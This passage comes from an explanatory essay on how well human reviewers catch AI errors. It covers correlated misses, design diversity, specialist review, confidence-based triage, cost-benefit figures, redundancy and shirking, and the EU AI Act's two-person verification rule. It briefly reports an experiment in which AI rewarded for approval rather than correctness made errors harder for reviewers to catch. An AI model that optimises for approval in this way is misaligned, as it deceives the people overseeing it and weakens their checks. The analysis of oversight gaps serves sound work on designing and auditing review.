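The forecast uses a reviewer's average miss rate across all kinds of case, 5.55%, and multiplies by it again for each extra reviewer. By that forecast, one reviewer would leave fewer errors than three actually do. It would take six reviewers to get below 23 errors.

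Even the middle column is optimistic, because it assumes that reviewers miss hard errors independently of one another. Suppose each reviewer misses half of the hard errors 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. The average is still 60%, so one reviewer leaves 240 errors, but two leave 180 and three leave 151. If every reviewer misses the same 240 errors, adding reviewers doesn't reduce that number.

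Bishop and Strigini (2014), in *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, worked out how bad this can get for two programs of the same kind. Their simplest limit applies equally well to reviewers:

P(both miss) ≤ miss rate on the hardest case × P(one misses)

If reviewers miss even the hardest errors at most 90% of the time, a second reviewer will on average miss at most 90% of the errors the first missed, or 216 of the 240. If nobody knows how often reviewers miss the hardest errors, that limit rises to 100%, and a second reviewer may not catch any errors the first missed.

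A second limit uses *k*, the failure rate on the hardest case divided by the rate on the easiest. If the average failure rate is fairly low, shared failures can't exceed (*k* + 1)² ÷ (4*k*) times the independence forecast. Among about 3,000 programs written for a simple mathematical problem, *k* was 2.25, so two programs would fail together at most 17% more often than forecast. For reviewers who miss 5% of the easiest errors and 60% of the hardest, *k* is 12 and the limit is 3.5 times the forecast. Bishop and Strigini say that nobody can yet credibly estimate how hard the cases are for a particular safety system, so the limits mainly show what a designer would need to know.

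### Giving the checker something different to work with

The alternative is a checker that finds different cases hard. *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) reviews how engineers try to make two versions of a safety program fail on different cases. It found no statistical evidence that could rank the methods. Experiments are expensive, and a method that works for one program may not work for the next. *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity* (Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky, 1999) adds that the published failure records of railway and aircraft systems with two different programs show that these systems are very reliable, but that they might have been just as reliable without the differences.

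Engineers generally believe that differences in overall approach help more than differences in detail. Littlewood and Strigini broadly agree, because a difference in approach tends to affect everything that follows, whereas using two programming languages protects mainly against coding slips. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who has different evidence or asks a different question should be a better check than one who looks at the same screen with a new checklist.

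Giving the checker new evidence is the best-supported way to improve a check. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, seeing a patient's history improved radiologists' diagnoses, but seeing the AI's estimates did not on average. Fact-checkers did better when they had search results and quotations. When a cancer doesn't show on an X-ray, another kind of test may be the only thing that helps.

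But evidence that looks new may come from the same source. If a nurse puts the wrong patient's name on a blood sample, retesting the sample will confirm the wrong result. A reviewer who opens the patient's summary may be reading something the same AI wrote. Engineers have made a similar mistake. Popov and colleagues say people still often assume that two safety systems must fail independently if they use different inputs and techniques, although earlier research had refuted this. Littlewood and Strigini advise designers to look for causes of failure that the two systems still share.

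The checker can also test the answer instead of working it out again. For example, it is hard to find the factors of a large number but easy to check them by multiplying them together. Littlewood and Strigini point out that only some tasks allow such a check. For other tasks, the designer has to settle for testing whether the answer is reasonable. A dose limit would probably have stopped the pharmacist who typed 0.68 mL of interferon instead of 0.068, but it wouldn't have stopped a wrong dose within the normal range. A tighter limit would catch more errors but raise more false alarms.

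A formal proof is the strictest check of this kind. A computer can verify that every step follows from the one before, and a programmer's misconceptions about geometry don't affect the result. In the recent repeat of the 1986 experiment, trying to prove that each program met the specification would have exposed the mistake about the smallest circle. It wouldn't have settled the ambiguity about angles, because a proof shows only that a program meets the specification as someone has translated it into mathematics, and that person can misread the original in the same way as the programmer.

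### Specialists and first judgements

Specialists are most useful when someone can tell in advance which cases are hard. In the two-class example, the AI makes 400 errors on the 1,000 hard cases. If a specialist reviews only those cases and misses 20% of the errors, 80 errors on hard cases and the 10 on easy cases remain. That total of 90 compares with 240 when an ordinary reviewer checks all 100,000 cases. If the organisation can recognise only half of the hard cases, about 250 errors remain after the specialist's review, roughly as many as after the ordinary reviewer's.

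The Stockholm study supports the idea, though with small numbers. Fully qualified radiologists caught 15 of the 17 haemorrhages that the best program missed, and the on-call radiologists caught 10. But grading cases by apparent difficulty isn't always enough to find the hard ones, since complexity grades barely predicted where the AI would fail in the study of 150 primary-care cases. A specialist may also share the AI's mistakes if the AI learned from specialists' labels.

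Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians judge every patient before they see the AI's answer. This won't make hard cases easier, and it is more work for clinicians, who have to do the whole job instead of glancing at a finished answer. If they may revise their diagnosis as soon as the AI's appears, a mistaken revision does as much harm as if they had seen the answer from the start. Keeping the original diagnosis on record at least makes it possible to count mistaken revisions.

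### Training the AI to suit its reviewers

Developers can also change which errors the AI makes. Ordinary training gives all errors equal weight, but an error matters less if the reviewer will catch it. In the two-class example, correcting 100 errors on easy cases prevents 5 uncaught errors, while correcting 100 on hard cases prevents 60. To train the AI to complement its reviewers, developers would weight each error by the chance that a reviewer would miss it.

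The result might be an AI that looks worse on its own, such as one that makes 1,000 errors per 100,000 cases, 900 on easy cases and 100 on hard ones. It makes more than twice as many errors as the other AI, but the reviewer misses only 105 of them, compared with 240 of the other AI's. However, this AI depends more on its reviewer. If tired reviewers missed 60% of all errors, on easy and hard cases alike, they would miss 600 of this AI's errors and 246 of the more accurate one's.

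Another option is an AI that *defers*, passing some cases to a person instead of answering. Amoei and colleagues mention a 2023 system by Dvijotham and others that learned when to defer to clinicians, with the aim of making the two more accurate together. The simplest rule is to hand over a case when the person is less likely than the AI to err. The AI errs on 40% of the hard cases in the example. If people working alone err on 30%, handing over all 1,000 would cut the errors from 400 to 300. If people err on 50%, errors would rise to 500. So deferral reduces errors only on cases where people are already less likely than the AI to make them.

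Studies of people and AI working together give little reason to expect a gain by default. Amoei and colleagues cite experiments by Bansal and others (2021) in which online workers and AI together outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone only under specific conditions. They also cite a 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and others, in which clinicians working with language models didn't reliably outperform the better of the two working alone.

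This kind of training requires cases with both a correct answer and people's judgements. It tailors the AI to the people who made those judgements, and a new team may find different cases hard. Developers must also reward the AI for being right rather than for winning approval, because rewarding approval made errors harder to catch in experiments by Wen and colleagues.

### Errors that nobody sends for review

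To save effort, many organisations review only the cases where a person and the AI disagree, or where the AI is unsure. Either method can correct many errors, but neither can catch an error that the person and the AI both make confidently, because nothing flags that case for review.

If an organisation selects cases by the AI's confidence, its records can hide this weakness. Suppose the AI in the two-class example passes its 2,000 least confident answers to a specialist, and these include 250 of its 410 errors. If the specialist corrects 200 of them, the records will suggest that the check catches 80% of errors. But the specialist never saw the other 160 errors, so the check actually catches 49%. In the fact-checking study, about half of the AI's errors fell outside the low-confidence group.

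Amoei and colleagues would select cases for review by a wider set of warning signs instead of reviewing a fixed share. Some signs come from the model, such as unsupported citations or answers that change when the model runs again. Others come from the patient, such as a rare or atypical illness. Signs from the patient are especially useful because they can flag a case even when the model's answer shows no uncertainty. But a confident wrong diagnosis for a patient who looks typical would still raise none of these signs.

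Checking a random sample of the accepted cases, as auditors do, could show how many errors get through, although a sample of 2,000 accepted answers in the confidence example would contain only about three errors. Whoever checks the sample needs better evidence than the original reviewer had, or they will miss the same errors.

### Does the check pay?

In the two-class example, the reviewer catches 169 errors but adds 199 by wrongly changing 0.2% of correct outputs. Review therefore raises the total from 410 to 440, and the organisation would have done better to leave the AI's answers alone. To break even, the reviewer would have to change fewer correct outputs:

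break-even rate = errors caught ÷ correct outputs = 169 ÷ 99,590 ≈ 0.17%

That is about one correct output in 590. With the original AI, the reviewer could have wrongly changed up to 2.1% of correct outputs before doing more harm than good. Even if the reviewer's habits haven't changed, they do net harm now that the AI has improved.

Extra reviewers make this worse if each of them can overrule the AI. Two would wrongly change up to 398 correct outputs between them, raising the total number of errors to about 540, and three would wrongly change up to 596, raising it to about 680. If two of the three had to agree on a change, they would catch about 151 errors, fewer than one reviewer does. But if their wrongful changes were independent, only about one would get through, and the total would fall to about 260. That independence is just as doubtful as the other kind, because some correct answers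 look wrong to everybody. If all three reviewers objected to the same 199 correct answers, the rule would prevent none of the wrongful changes.

Finding out whether review reduces errors is much easier than measuring how many errors it misses. An organisation needs to investigate only the outputs that reviewers changed, because review reduces errors only if corrections outnumber wrongful changes. In the example, reviewers changed 368 outputs, and 46% of the changes were corrections. The investigators should work without knowing which answer came from the AI, and they need better evidence than the reviewer had.

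An error count treats all errors as equally harmful, but they rarely are. Missing a cancer usually does more harm than ordering an unnecessary scan. Suppose that each review costs €2, an uncaught error does €5,000 of harm, and a wrongful change does €500. One reviewer then costs €200,000, prevents €845,000 of harm by catching 169 errors, and causes €99,500 of harm through wrongful changes. The check has a net benefit of about €545,000, although it introduces more errors than it removes. With the other figures unchanged, its costs and harms would exceed its benefits if an uncaught error did less than about €1,770 of harm.

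The cost of each error caught shows where to spend more money:

| Check | Cost | Errors caught | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, original AI | €200,000 | 2,041 | €98 |
| One reviewer, improved AI | €200,000 | 169 | €1,180 |
| Adding a second reviewer | €200,000 | 96 | €2,070 |
| Adding a third reviewer | €200,000 | 58 | €3,470 |
| Specialist on the 1,000 hard cases only | €50,000 | 320 | €156 |

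The specialist costs €50 a case, 25 times as much as an ordinary reviewer, but costs far less per error caught. Even if the specialist wrongly changed 5% of the correct answers in this group, that would add only 30 errors. These savings depend on recognising the hard cases, so an organisation should check whether it can do so before paying for more general review.

### What can be claimed for the check

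Suppose the organisation audits the improved AI on 23,400 cases and finds 96 errors, 56 of which reviewers missed. The conditional miss rate is 58%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 68%. A cautious estimate would use the upper end. The AI errs on 0.41% of cases, and 68% of that is 0.28%, or about 280 uncaught errors per 100,000 cases.

The AI's error rate is also only an estimate. Calculating an interval directly from the 56 uncaught errors in 23,400 cases allows for both uncertainties and gives an upper limit of about 310. Multiplying the two average rates would have given 23, and using a more cautious value for either average, however cautious, would not correct that figure. Wrongful changes have to be added separately.

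Any such claim covers one version of the AI, one group of reviewers and one mix of cases. Amoei and colleagues would require a new audit after every material change to the model and give named people the power to pause it. They also want hospitals to keep recalculating the paired counts from samples of everyday work, to watch for a rise in the shared-error rate or a fall in the number of clinicians' errors that the model catches. Either would suggest that the model was complementing clinicians less well, which can happen even as its average accuracy improves.

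Neither sign can replace the conditional miss rate. When the AI in the two-class example improved, shared errors fell, but the conditional miss rate rose from 14% to 59%.

Repeating a large audit for every update may be impractical, particularly if the supplier changes the model often. But the people in the first audit judged the cases without seeing the AI's answers, so the organisation can run the new version on the same cases and compare its errors with their judgements. The comparison wouldn't show how the new version's answers influence reviewers, and it would mean little if the supplier had used those cases for training.

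Amoei and colleagues also want hospitals to decide in advance what result would rule a model out. Their example limit is a shared-error rate of 1.2 times the independence forecast. As explained earlier, even a pair with independent errors would pass that test in only 3% of 1,000-case audits.

A limit on the ratio alone can also favour the more harmful system. At the hospital audit's error rates, a ratio of 1.2 means 855 shared errors per 100,000 cases. The improved AI in the two-class example has a ratio above 10 but leaves only 240 shared errors. Amoei and colleagues partly guard against this by setting a separate accuracy standard and a tighter ceiling on shared errors in cases where serious harm is possible.

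A limit on the shared-error rate itself would be more closely tied to harm and might be easier to test. If the hospital could tolerate 2%, a pair with independent errors would pass in about 94% of 1,000-case audits. The pair in the hospital audit would still be in doubt, because the upper end of its interval is 2.5%. But 2% may be far too high for serious errors, and lowering the limit soon requires a larger audit.

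### When a second check makes people less careful

The calculations above assume that people work just as carefully when they know there is another check. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this assumption can be wrong. After September 11, 2001, American authorities rushed to put more guards at nuclear sites, which Sagan argued could make the sites less secure.

In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) summarises Sagan's three reasons why adding safeguards can make a system less safe. One cause can defeat all the safeguards at once. People may check less thoroughly if they know that others are checking too, which Sagan calls social shirking. And people who feel safer may take more risks. In AI review, the single cause could be a case that is hard for everyone. A reviewer might also skim a case because a colleague will see it next, or managers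 might release an AI with less testing because a person will check its work.

Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, describes two fighter pilots who were each supposed to confirm the identity of two helicopters. The second pilot couldn't see them clearly and reported only that there were two. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly. Norman's example is the Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because its switches were upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. He suspects that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to find the fault. He may be right, but the crash doesn't prove it, because the fault may have been hard for anyone to see.

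Sagan's critics mostly accepted that these things can happen but disputed how much they matter. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) showed that this depends heavily on how much people shirk. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a single guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each extra guard. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming they fail independently.

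| Guards | Subtract 15 points each time | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, even a third guard does slight harm. Under the mildest assumption, extra guards always help, though less each time. Bunn found no public data on which assumption is closer to the truth, and recommended mock attacks to test them. An organisation could similarly plant errors and vary how many reviewers see each case. Bunn noted that a mock attack may not reveal shirking because guards know when an exercise is under way, so reviewers shouldn't know which cases are tests.

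Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thought Sagan had exaggerated the dangers of redundancy. He distinguished failures in which one part causes another to fail from those in which an outside cause affects both. In AI review, the first is like the AI influencing the reviewer, and the second is like a case being hard for both. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, considered redundancy of little relevance to guards. According to Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, his reason was that a single guard can't necessarily do the whole job. That objection is weaker for AI review, because one reviewer usually can do the whole job.

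Ghaffarzadegan built a computer simulation of Sagan's three mechanisms. Common causes, such as guards who secretly worked for the attackers, made security fall after an initial rise. Shirking wasted effort and worsened that effect. The false sense of safety left the system more vulnerable but didn't reduce security by itself. Because the simulation is based on Sagan's assumptions, it can show that they lead to his conclusion but not how often they hold in practice.

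Ghaffarzadegan also reports Carroll's view that the most important effect of redundancy is that it makes us feel safe. This is a good reason to be strict about claims, because managers who believe 23 errors remain after review are likely to take risks they wouldn't take if they knew there were 240.

### Europe's two-person rule

The EU's AI Act will require two human checks for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a security camera to a name. Under the fifth paragraph of Article 14, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI, an organisation may not act on such an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of 27 July 2026). The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats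 it as disproportionate.

The rule isn't in force yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. The Commission's page marks no change to the wording of this paragraph, but the amendments postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 14, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* by the law firm Steptoe. That part will apply from 2 December 2027 for the group of systems that includes remote biometric identification. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same date.

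Requiring two people to confirm a match should prevent some false identifications, but probably fewer than multiplying their error rates would suggest. The software looks for the most similar face it can find, so when it is wrong, it has often chosen someone who looks like the person on camera. People find those cases hard too. Suppose each verifier confirms 55% of false matches between people who look alike and 5% of the rest, and each kind makes up half of the total. Each verifier then confirms 30% of all false matches. If their errors were independent, both would confirm 9% of false matches, but in this example both confirm about 15%.

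The rule also reduces only false matches. If each verifier wrongly rejects 5% of correct matches, the two together could reject up to 10%. That may be acceptable to avoid stopping the wrong person. But the rule doesn't help when the software fails to recognise someone, because there is no identification to verify.

The value of using two verifiers depends largely on what "separately" means in practice. According to a recital in the Act's explanatory introduction, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two people may include the person operating the system, who might already have seen the software's match and begun to believe it. Article 14 doesn't require either verifier to judge before seeing the match or to use different evidence. It does require that the people overseeing a system be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. Awareness may not be enough, since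 the physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues did worse with wrong advice despite 20 hours of training on AI.

An organisation could make the second person more useful while still complying with the rule. One verifier could compare the camera image with several similar faces, without knowing which one the software chose, and say whether any of them is the same person. The other could look at evidence that doesn't involve faces, such as records of where the named person was at the time. The organisation could also slip known false matches between similar-looking people into the ordinary work and count how often both verifiers confirm them.
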